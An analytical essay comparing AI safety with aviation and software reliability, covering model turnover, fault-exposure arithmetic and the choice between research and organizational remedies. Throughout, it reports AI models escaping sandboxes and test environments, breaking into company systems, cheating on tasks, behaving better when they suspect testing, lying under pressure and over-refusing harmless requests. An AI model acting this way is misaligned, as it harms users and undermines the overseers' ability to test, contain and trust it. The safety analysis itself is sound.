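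The AISI case has the same mixture. AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, which was its standard practice then but no longer is, and Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI (2026) has since tightened its test environment and also investigated alignment failures as a contributing cause, without choosing between the two explanations.

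The system-safety view has two weaknesses. Its claim that technical and human or organizational causes act together is nearly impossible to refute, because almost any accident has both if an investigator looks far enough. The claim is also compatible with a shift in their relative importance. Dobbe himself relays Leveson's claim that reliability was a good proxy for safety when most accidents involved component failures, but no longer is. Leveson's claim describes a shift in causes over time, which is doubtful for aviation, where investigators have blamed equipment for a minority of accidents since at least 1930.

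The other weakness is specific to AI agents. Dobbe's weather model is safe because pilots and instruments catch its mistakes, and the model does nothing to get past the pilots. OpenAI's agents got past the barriers around them by exploiting previously unknown flaws. It is much harder to design a safe system around an unreliable part when that part may work against the design, and the difficulty grows as the part becomes more capable.

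Dobbe agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares more than his tone suggests, because he too describes a gap in knowledge. He applies Leveson's "curse of flexibility" to general-purpose AI. The strength of materials limits what a bridge engineer can build, but software has no such limit and can become too complex for anyone to understand. He considers large models the extreme case. He concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is a contradiction in terms and that many safety-critical settings should use simpler models.

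### What the disagreement comes down to

Much of the dispute is about which failures people have in mind, so each side can be right about its own subject. Yudkowsky and Soares are writing about AI more capable than any human, and would not be much reassured if every company sealed its test environments. *Unsafe at any AUC* explicitly rejects questions about hypothetical future inventions, on the grounds that they distract from real systems.

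Researchers disagree about whether today's failures predict later ones. Cawley (2026) reports on the Gray Swan results under a headline quoting the view that they do: *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Some experimental evidence supports this view. InternetUA mentions August 2026 research by Anthropic in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour. If the link is general, reducing everyday cheating also reduces the larger danger, and developers whose models have low cheating rates are making progress on both. But a model that behaves well mainly when it suspects a test would have the same low measured rates.

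The other real disagreement is whether a precaution exists. For each view, some finding would count against it, though nobody has yet collected the evidence:

| View | Is there a known precaution? | What would count against the view |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody understands the models | Not for the failures that matter most | Developers repeatedly predict how new models behave in real use, including their rare failures |
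| Organizations are the main problem | Usually, and companies neglect it | Careful companies have serious failures about as often as careless ones |
| Causes act together | Yes, in the design of the whole system | Better models prevent most harm whatever the organization around them does |

Researchers disagree about what counts as a precaution. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that tests before release can no longer be the main safeguard because of evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested. It calls for staged releases, live monitoring and repeated authorization. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside also recommend slow rollouts. These are organizational responses to a gap in knowledge, and they don't require a theory of how models work.

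Taken to its limit, this reasoning makes it hard to distinguish ignorance from neglect. Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide halt to the development of more capable AI. If not building a system counts as an available precaution, any disaster that follows a public warning is an adoption failure, however little anyone understood the system. Otherwise, it is a knowledge gap. Few people would say that the Comet's designers neglected a precaution by building the aircraft, but few had warned them that the first crash might leave no chance to learn from it.

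## Does rapid change keep frontier AI at an early stage?

Frontier AI may change too fast to mature. Developers replace a model before its users have found its faults, and the new model has new faults. The industry would then keep meeting each problem for the first time, as the Comet's designers did in the early 1950s. Downer's theory suggests this, since he credits the reliability of airliners partly to how slowly their makers change them. The 1938 finding that newer aircraft had more accidents also suggests it.

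The argument depends on how much each model is used and how much of it carries over to the next one. Release dates show only how quickly models are replaced.

### A new Opus every ten weeks

Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists when each Claude model stops working for customers. This is the Opus line since the spring of 2025:

| Model | Date | Retirement |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | 14 May 2025 | 15 June 2026 |
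| Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 5 August 2026 |
| Opus 4.5 | 1 November 2025 | 22 January 2027 (planned) |
| Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | Not before 5 February 2027 |
| Opus 4.7 | 16 April 2026 | Not before 16 April 2027 |
| Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | Not before 28 May 2027 |
| Opus 5 | 24 July 2026 | Not before 24 July 2027 |
| Opus 5.5 | 22 September 2026 | Not before 22 September 2027 |

(The first three dates come from the models' names and can be a few weeks earlier than the public release. The other five assume that Anthropic sets the earliest retirement date one year after release, as it did for Fable 5.2.)

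That is eight versions in 16 months, or about one every ten weeks. New Mythos versions have come out at a similar pace. According to *Behold Mythos!*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic gave a strictly limited group access to Mythos Preview in early April 2026. Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 followed in June, September and November. By comparison, the Airbus A320 entered service in 1988, and airlines were still flying aircraft of that family in 2025. The Aloha Airlines 737 was 19 years old when its skin tore open.

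Users continue to gain experience with a model after its successor appears, however. In early December 2026 customers could still use Opus 4.6, although Anthropic had released four newer versions of Opus. The five retired Claude models with a 2025 date in their names each lasted 12 to 14 months. So users have about a year to find a model's faults, but for most of that year their discoveries are useful mainly for its successors. Retirement then ends most outside study. Anthropic lists researchers' loss of access among the downsides, and *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* attributes retirements to the expense and complexity of keeping old models available. The company keeps the models' weights, the numbers that training produced, so it could still re-examine a retired model after an accident.

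### How much failure can a million uses leave?

Software engineers have a simple way to calculate how use affects hidden faults. *A conservative theory for long-term reliability-growth prediction* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 1996) gives an upper limit on a program's expected failure rate without needing to know how often each fault causes a failure. *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 2002), which came out of research for the British nuclear industry, restates the proof.

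Suppose that a program has N hidden faults, and that its developers fix each one the first time it causes a failure. One of these faults causes failures at a rate λ per use. The chance that it has stayed hidden through T uses is e^(−λT), where e is about 2.718. If it has shown itself, it is gone and contributes nothing. Its expected contribution to the failure rate is therefore

λ × e^(−λT)

For a frequent fault the second factor is tiny, because somebody has almost certainly run into it. A very rare fault has probably survived, but λ itself is tiny. The worst case lies in between. The derivative of the expression with respect to λ is (1 − λT) × e^(−λT), which is zero when λ = 1/T. The most troublesome fault is thus one that should have appeared about once by now. It has a 37% chance of still being there, and its expected contribution is 1/(eT). No fault can contribute more than that, so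 all N together contribute at most

N/(eT)

With 100 faults and a million uses, the limit is about 3.7 failures per 100,000 uses.

This limit applies to an average, so a particular program can exceed it. The limit also falls slowly, since a tenfold improvement takes ten times as much use. Bishop and Bloomfield calculated that a program with N faults could need up to N/e billion hours of use and repair to reach one failure per billion hours, roughly what American regulators require of critical systems on airliners. For 100 faults, that is 37 billion hours. Fewer hours are needed if only dangerous faults count, because in some safety-related systems these made up 3 to 10% of the total.

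### Adding turnover

The program in Bishop and Bloomfield's model changes only through repairs. The extension below adds design turnover and is this reference's own illustration, not a published result.

Each version gets T uses. The developers then replace a random fraction r of the system. Every part they remove takes its original faults with it, found or not, and the new parts bring in the same number of fresh ones. After many versions, a share r of the faults is new in the current version, a share r(1 − r) came in with the version before, a share r(1 − r)² with the one before that, and so on. By the end of the current version's run, these groups have been through T, 2T and 3T uses, so a fault in them can contribute at most 1/(eT), 1/(2eT) and 1/(3eT). Adding up all the groups gives

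N/(eT) × r × (1 + (1 − r)/2 + (1 − r)²/3 + …) = N/(eT) × −r ln(r)/(1 − r)

where ln is the natural logarithm. With the same 100 faults and a million uses per version, the limits are:

| Share replaced in each version | Multiplier | Failures per 100,000 uses at the end of a version's run, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| 10% | 0.26 | 0.9 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 0.95 | 3.5 |
| Nearly 100% | 1 | 3.7 |

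Turnover makes less difference here than one would expect from the argument about rapid change. Replacing everything each time raises the limit only about fourfold compared with replacing a tenth, while ten times more use per version divides every figure in the last column by ten. The formula doesn't include calendar time, so a version that people use a billion times in ten weeks can be much better tested than one they use a million times in ten years.

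The table makes fast replacement look better than it is, because it describes the end of each version's run. On the first day, the new faults have had no exposure, and the formula doesn't limit how often they cause failures. Each fault causes at most one failure before the developers fix it, and each version adds rN new faults, so a cruder limit on the long-run average is rN/T. This limit is 1 failure per 100,000 uses if the developers replace a tenth each time, and 10 per 100,000 if they replace everything.

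### A billion users and a one-in-ten-billion failure

More than a billion people use AI. If each asked one question a day, AI systems would be used more than three times as often in a single day as fourth-generation airliners had flown in total by the end of 2025. A question involves much less than a flight, and those uses are spread across many models. But even a model that is the newest for only ten weeks clearly gets enough use to expose common faults in ordinary conversation. OpenAI, for example, began withdrawing its flattering version of GPT-4o after three days.

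A rare fault, however, may cause no accident before the model is replaced. If a fault causes a disaster once in ten billion uses, and the model gets a billion uses before its developer replaces it, the chance of a disaster in that time is a little under 10%. If the design stayed the same, the fault would eventually cause one disaster, and the developer would then fix it. If every new version replaced the old fault with an equally rare new one, 100 versions would produce nine or ten such disasters on average, each from a fault that nobody had seen before. At one version every ten weeks, 100 versions take about 19 years.

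A clean record gives little reassurance about such faults. Bishop and Bloomfield compare their method with one by Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, which assumes that all failure rates are equally likely. Under Littlewood and Strigini's method, a system that has survived T uses without failing has only an even chance of surviving another T. Bishop and Bloomfield's method gives at least 75% if the system started with a single fault, but few people would accept either chance if a failure would be catastrophic.

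Failures that have only just become possible could not have appeared in earlier use. If an earlier model could not get into a company's network, no amount of chatting with it would show what a later model would do inside one. The relevant abilities are still growing. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known security flaws in an Anthropic test, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off.

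Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its case for safety partly on experience with earlier models, which it argues makes severe, undiscovered misalignment unlikely in the new ones. Aviation regulators reason similarly about a new airliner that closely resembles an old one. But Anthropic also lists as a limitation that a model's abilities and inclinations might change suddenly with scale. The earlier record would then stop being relevant. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) has a similar worry about Anthropic's tests for biological threats. He thinks the latest small improvement probably didn't cross a dangerous line, but he expects some later model to bring a step change and isn't convinced that the tests will catch it in advance.

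### Finding a fault is not fixing it

The calculation so far assumes that developers fix each fault as soon as it appears, without affecting anything else. This is roughly true of a cargo door, since a better latch does not change how the engines run. Retraining a model can affect much more than the fault it is meant to fix. Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models, contain several examples of one behaviour improving while another gets worse.

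In some security-related coding tests, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but Anthropic found that it also refused more harmless ones. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models and more often followed instructions to lie. Some responses from Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to people discussing suicide and self-harm had become worse. Anthropic addressed most of this by changing the standing instructions on its own chat website, and left fixes in training to future releases. Changing those instructions presumably doesn't help companies that build products on the models with their own instructions.

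Other faults persist from one model to the next. Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's description of Mythos 5.2, which "like previous models" shows subtle but pervasive failures of judgment, such as citing research that is only superficially relevant or overrating the novelty of small variations on existing work. Testers have already seen many such faults, and more time with each model would help little because developers don't have a fix that works. This is probably the most serious objection to blaming rapid change for AI's immaturity.

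Bishop and Bloomfield allow for slow repairs. If a fault causes d failures before the developers fix it, the limit rises to Nd/(eT). With d at 1,000, the limit for 100 faults and a million uses is 3.7 failures per 100 uses, which is too high to be much use. Calendar time also matters here, because if a repair has to wait for the next version, every additional user adds failures in the meantime. Faults that nobody notices don't get repaired at all, as with the two companies that had no idea Claude had broken into their systems.

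The formula also works only if the pattern of use is stable. When Anthropic searched its transcripts for more intrusions like Claude's first four, a first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review, and the search found no other case as severe. Yet Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in most runs of the simulation built to provoke such behaviour. A tendency that is almost invisible in one kind of use can be almost certain to appear in another, so a billion ordinary conversations reveal little about how a model behaves when hacking.

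Test runs add to T only if the model would act the same way outside the test. Cheema calls this property evaluation invariance, and developers can't assume it holds for models that often suspect they are being tested. No one knows N for a large model, or even what would count as a single fault in one. The formula shows which quantities matter, but it can't forecast a failure rate for AI.

### From 39% to 3.1%

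Lessons from one frontier model seem to help with the next, despite rapid change. The best recent evidence comes from tests in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, tools and networks an AI agent can reach. Anthropic deliberately weakened the sandbox and counted how often a model used credentials or files from outside it. By Anthropic's own figures, Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2, five months and two releases later, did so in 3.1%. The figure for Opus 5.5, from another line of models, was 3.3%, so whatever Anthropic learned seems to have carried across lines as well.

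The improvement is narrower than these figures suggest. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes an Anthropic test that gives models routine tasks and puts something helpful just outside a weakened sandbox. Recent Claude models still reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, though they went on to misbehave there far less often than earlier models. While an external partner was testing Mythos 5.1, the model also exploited a sandbox flaw to read files outside the sandbox, which Anthropic rated low in severity. Some of the fall in misbehaviour may also be due to models' awareness of being tested, which shaped Mythos 5.2's choices more often than those of earlier models. Test awareness is less likely to explain the whole fall, because it rose modestly while misbehaviour fell by a factor of more than 12.

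Training can change many of a model's weights and still leave much of its behaviour, good and bad, unchanged. So some faults persist as models change, though nobody has measured what share.

Some lessons also last because they are stored outside the model. Anthropic now runs Siren on new Claude models before release, so the test stays when the model changes, a little like the rule about oval windows. O'Rahilly and Kaviani found that simple measures in the surrounding software cut how often models reached outside the sandbox by up to 96%. These included describing the sandbox and its rules to the model and giving it a way to report holes. A developer can keep these measures when it replaces the model, so the whole system changes less than the model does. But the measures may not keep working. OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment through previously unknown flaws, and a more capable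 model will find more of them.

### Old flaws in new software

Ordinary software is a counterexample, because it also changes constantly, yet many of its failures are old ones. Each year MITRE, a non-profit that works for the US government, ranks the classes of flaw behind newly reported security holes. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) lists cross-site scripting first, in which a website passes on text from one visitor that then runs as a program in another visitor's browser. SQL injection, in which text typed into a form reaches a database as a command, is second.

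Programmers have known since around 2000 about both flaws and their remedy, which is to make sure that the software never treats a visitor's text as code. These flaws are therefore failures to adopt a known remedy. Missing authorization, where a program fails to check whether users are allowed to do what they request, rose from ninth place to fourth.

The number of records for cross-site scripting grew by more than 3,000 in a year, and for SQL injection by almost 1,000, according to MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025). These increases don't show that software became more dangerous to use, because MITRE counts reports without measuring how much software exists, and the organizations that publish the reports named a cause more often (in 67% of records, up from 53%). MITRE also changed how it calculates the ranking. The most common flaws also aren't always the most harmful. The US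 cybersecurity agency CISA's catalogue of flaws known to have been exploited contained only seven of the year's cross-site scripting flaws and four of the SQL injection flaws, although CISA (2025) announced MITRE's list as the weaknesses that attackers exploit.

Still, the ranking is good evidence that an industry can keep making old mistakes while its products change quickly. Each new website gives a programmer another chance to forget a standard precaution, so rapid change can keep faults common even when the remedy is well known. Frontier AI already has failures of this kind, such as the test environments with an open internet connection. Misalignment is different, because developers have no remedy for a reckless model that is as dependable as the one for SQL injection.

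Software security also suggests that engineers can find faults before users run into them. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, told Anthropic that each round of work with Claude models had left fewer and subtler bugs in the Firefox browser. Even so, Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's discovery figures. A better search can find many faults that would otherwise take a lot of use to expose, at least in code that someone can read. It can also show that N was larger than anyone had thought.

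### Would slower or more gradual releases help?

Releasing models half as often would help less than it seems to if each one contained twice as much change. If a developer who replaces 10% of a system with each version skips every second release, each remaining version gets twice the use but replaces 19% of the system, because it combines two rounds of change. In the illustration above, the limit at the end of a run then falls by only about a quarter. For a developer who replaces 90% each time, skipping every second release cuts the limit almost in half, because most of the skipped version's faults never reach a user. The benefit of a slower pace therefore depends on how much of the system each version replaces, which nobody has measured. It also depends on developers fixing what users find, since the extra months do not help with faults that developers can see but cannot repair.

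The pace of change may well increase. Mowshowitz cites an estimate by METR that AI is speeding up research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9. If new versions come out more often as a result, without a matching rise in use, each version will get less exposure than the one before.

In a staged release, a developer gives a model to a small group before everyone else. This reduces the damage that common faults do before somebody finds them, but the arithmetic stays the same, and a small group uses the model relatively few times. After 10,000 uses, the upper limit on the failure rate from 100 faults is still 3.7 per 1,000 uses, and the chance that the one-in-ten-billion disaster has occurred is one in a million. Rare faults are more likely to be found if they also cause frequent minor trouble and somebody investigates it, but neither Amoco nor BP investigated the eight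 earlier releases at the Texas City refinery.

The early users must also resemble the later ones. Anthropic offers Fable 5.2 to everybody but requires organizations in cybersecurity and biomedical research to apply for Mythos 5.2, which has looser safeguards. Mythos users can find faults that appear only in hacking or laboratory work and that millions of ordinary conversations with Fable would probably not reveal. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, so a fault that either group finds can lead to a repair in both.

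## Does the type of cause decide the type of remedy?

A remedy need not be of the same type as the cause. A staged release is an organizational remedy for a technical problem, since it limits who can use a model before anyone has found all its faults. Two of aviation's best-known safety devices are technical remedies for people's mistakes. Safety work often mixes types in this way, which weakens the common inference that effort should go into governance if most failures are organizational, or into research if most are technical.

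### Terrain warning

In December 1972 the crew of an Eastern Airlines jet near Miami were so busy with a landing-gear warning that they did not notice the autopilot had disconnected. The aircraft descended into the Everglades, and more than 100 people died. Investigators commonly blame the pilots for such accidents, but the best-known remedy was a device, the ground proximity warning system. *80 Years of Aviation Safety* (Young, 2025) describes how the engineer Don Bateman led the development of the system, which used a radio altimeter to measure the height above the ground. It gave little warning of a steep mountain ahead. In the 1990s Honeywell introduced an enhanced version that compared the aircraft's position with a nearly worldwide terrain database.

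Sources credit the equipment with reducing these crashes by about 90%. Young cites an Airbus analysis in which the rate fell by a factor of seven, or 86%, between 1997 and 2017. NBAA (2026), an American business aviation association, credits the newer equipment with a 98% reduction among airlines over two decades. Airbus's own comparison of jet generations shows an 87% reduction.

None of these figures isolates the device's effect. The third generation of jets also brought electronic displays and computers that improved navigation. Airbus averages its rates over the years from 1958 to 2025, so much of the second generation's record comes from decades with poorer training and air traffic control. The fall since 1997 is a before-and-after comparison, and other safety measures were being introduced at the same time. In 1992 the Flight Safety Foundation had set up a task force of more than 150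 people from across the industry to halve these crashes in five years. It issued a checklist in six languages and a two-volume training aid. Oster and colleagues also mention better flight simulators and navigational aids.

Comparing aircraft with and without the device is more informative. An early study by the CAA, Britain's aviation regulator, found signs of a decline in such crashes in the United States, which required the equipment, but no signs of one worldwide. Young reports a Dutch study of 156 crashes into terrain between 1988 and 1994, in which 75% of the aircraft had no warning system. The difference in crash rates depends on how much these aircraft flew. If they made half of all flights, they crashed three times as often per flight as equipped aircraft, and if they made a quarter, nine times as often. They may also have belonged to poorer airlines with other problems. *SE001*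 (Potter, 2006), an FAA report to a joint safety team of government and industry, states that no US-registered airplane with the enhanced system had crashed this way by May 2006.

The device very probably prevented many crashes, since these comparisons agree and it is obvious how a warning would help. But the "about 90%" figure reflects the combined effect of everything the industry did over the period, including the device.

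Airlines also had to install the warning system before it could prevent crashes. American regulators required them to do so in the mid-1970s, yet most of the aircraft in the Dutch study still lacked it some 15 years later. ICAO's *Aviation Safety* reports that almost 99% of flights now have some form of terrain warning. The remaining risk is mostly outside the newest airliners. Airbus records no such crash by a fourth-generation jet in the past decade. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, reports that 48 people died in 2025 when a turboprop flew into terrain in the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics.

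### Collision avoidance

The second device, TCAS, warns pilots of nearby aircraft. As *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) explains, TCAS projects both flight paths forward, assumes the pilot will take five seconds to react, and chooses to climb or descend depending on which leaves more vertical space. If both aircraft have TCAS, one system chooses first and signals the other which direction to avoid. American regulators required TCAS on large aircraft after collisions over San Diego in 1978 and Cerritos, California, in 1986.

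The risk of a mid-air collision per flight hour has fallen almost a hundredfold since 1970, even though jets now fly eight times as many hours. TCAS can't account for the whole decline, because airlines adopted it widely only from the mid-1990s, and controllers had been getting better radar and automatic conflict alerts since the 1970s. The present rate is about one collision in 650 million flight hours, or roughly one every nine years, and so few collisions make the estimate very uncertain.

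Simulations, which give a cleaner estimate, suggest that TCAS cuts the risk by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft has it, and about 62 if both have it and both crews obey. A technical remedy for human error thus still needs people who have learned when to trust it. If one crew ignores the advice in a tenth of encounters, and this is no worse than its aircraft having no TCAS, the factor drops to about 37. It can be worse, as in 2002, when one crew over Überlingen in Germany followed a controller's instruction that contradicted TCAS, and two aircraft collided.

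### Rules for technical hazards

Organizational remedies can also address technical causes. The 1852 law on steamboat boilers addressed explosions through inspection and testing. An inspector could reject a weak boiler without fully understanding why boilers burst.

Lithium batteries are a current example. A battery fire can destroy an aircraft, and Airbus estimates that passengers carried 20 to 25 billion portable electronic devices in 2025. Airlines cannot redesign their passengers' phones and power banks, so regulators publish guidance on how to carry them, and airlines train crews to fight the fires. Airbus does not estimate how many fires these measures prevent.

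Such rules often depend on technical knowledge. Airlines manage metal fatigue partly by inspecting aircraft often enough to catch cracks while they are small, which works only if engineers know how fast cracks grow. Engineers misjudged that rate for the Aloha Airlines 737, and the inspections missed the danger.

### Do crew training and safety management work?

The evidence for the main organizational remedies is weaker than the evidence for the devices. Crew resource management teaches pilots to share information, divide the work and challenge one another's mistakes. FlightGlobal counts it among the probable reasons for safer flying. Baker's team found that American mishaps involving poor crew interaction fell by about two-thirds between the mid-1980s and around 2000, but there was no comparison group. *Does crew resource management training work?* (2006) reviewed 28 published evaluations,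 in aviation and elsewhere, and described the training's true impact as "yet to be determined". Later reviews have not found a clear link to fewer accidents either.

A safety management system is an organization's planned, documented way of finding and dealing with hazards, with named people responsible and regular checks. In *A Systematic Review of the Effectiveness of Safety Management Systems*, written for Australia's transport accident investigator, Thomas (2012) searched 2,009 articles and found 37 that measured effects on safety. Only one was a randomized trial, and it did not measure safety outcomes. Eighteen relied entirely on what people said about safety in their own organizations. Only four compared management systems with objective data on rare, catastrophic accidents, and their results were inconsistent. In one of them, scores from a standard European audit did not predict injuries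 or leaks of hazardous material.

*Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) provides the best estimate of an effect. The study matched American workplaces certified for safety management with similar uncertified ones and compared how injuries changed in each group. Certification reduced cases of injury and illness by 20%. Workplaces that were already safer were also more likely to seek a certificate, so a simple comparison would have exaggerated the benefit. Matching removes only the differences that researchers can measure, but this is still far better evidence than a survey of managers' opinions. However, the study covers everyday injuries, and BP's managers at Texas City had been falsely reassured by their figures for such injuries.

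Fatal air crashes are probably too rare for anyone to run a convincing trial of these programmes. Airbus counted 0.09 fatal accidents per million jet flights in 2025. At that rate, a trial would need about a billion flights, or 30 years of the world's jet traffic, to have an 80% chance of detecting a halving of accidents by the usual statistical standard. So the lack of proof that these programmes prevent disasters is weak evidence that they fail. Comparing them with devices is also unfair, because engineers can simulate a collision warning millions of times and count one type of accident, while better management might prevent a few accidents of every type.

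### Where the next $10 million does most good

Even when a remedy matches its cause, the most common cause may not be the best one to work on. Suppose an industry has 100 accidents a year, 70 from organizational factors and 30 from technical failures, and another $10 million to spend on safety.

| | Better management | Better equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents of the relevant type each year | 70 | 30 |
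| Share of them that $10 million would prevent | 2% | 10% |
| Accidents prevented | 1.4 | 3 |
| Average deaths per accident | 5 | 1 |
| Deaths prevented | 7 | 3 |

Equipment prevents twice as many accidents as management does, although it addresses less than half as many, but management saves more lives because the accidents it prevents are deadlier. If the industry has already bought the cheap improvements in management, and another $10 million would prevent only 0.5% of the accidents that management addresses, that money would save 1.75 lives and equipment would be the better choice again. The benefit is the number of accidents multiplied by their severity and by the share that the money prevents, and a cause share measures only the number of accidents.

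Real differences in severity can be larger than those in the table. ICAO attributes nearly a quarter of the world's air deaths to flights into terrain, which make up 3% of accidents, so each kills about ten times as many people as other accidents do on average. In the Asia-Pacific region, the most common accidents in 2025 were ground damage and tail strikes, according to IATA.

### Research first or adoption first in AI?

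Companies had neglected a known precaution in most of the AI incidents of 2025 and 2026. That isn't enough to decide where to spend more money, because counting incidents leaves out cost and severity.

*Unsafe at any AUC* leans towards putting adoption first, which looks attractive because the remedies are cheap and some have measured effects. Kouremetis found that stricter instructions sharply reduced cheating, and O'Rahilly and Kaviani found that simple changes to the surrounding software could greatly reduce how often agents reached outside a sandbox. OpenAI already had a monitor but had not switched it on for the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. A company can use all of these remedies without knowing why models misbehave.

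These measures may stop working as models become more capable. If adoption means better management in general, there is little evidence that it prevents rare catastrophes, even in industries with decades of accident records.

People who favour research first care more about severity. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the worst failure to kill everyone. They want a halt to development more than a bigger research budget, but if they are right about the danger, even a small chance of finding a remedy is very valuable. If losing control of an AI system would do 10,000 times as much harm as one of the 2026 break-ins, research that lowered its probability by 0.1 percentage points would prevent as much expected harm as stopping ten break-ins.

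A remedy inside the model would also reach every copy, including those run by careless customers. Opus 5's refusals in Anthropic's replays suggest such remedies are possible. Some precautions need research before they are worth adopting. For example, a company can run every recommended test and learn little if the model recognizes that it is being tested.

But both numbers in the severity calculation are guesses, and nobody knows how much another year of research would lower the probability of disaster. Companies can also leave promising research unused, as Anthropic did when it released the version of Mythos 5 trained without exercises in accepting failure.

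Technical and organizational work can each make the other more productive. Anthropic could search 481 million transcripts for intrusions only because AI models did most of the reading, so a technical tool made an organizational check practical. The staged releases and repeated authorization that the Institute for Security and Technology recommends are organizational measures that would give researchers more time before a model reaches everyone. That time helps only if someone uses it to look for faults and can fix them.

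Precautions that need few resources should come first. Sealing a test network, for example, takes little away from research on misalignment and mostly needs different people. After that, the case for research grows stronger as models become more capable, because containment gets harder and failures get worse. Containment and research then compete more directly for researchers' time and computing power, and a company that delays a release to study a fault also loses revenue.
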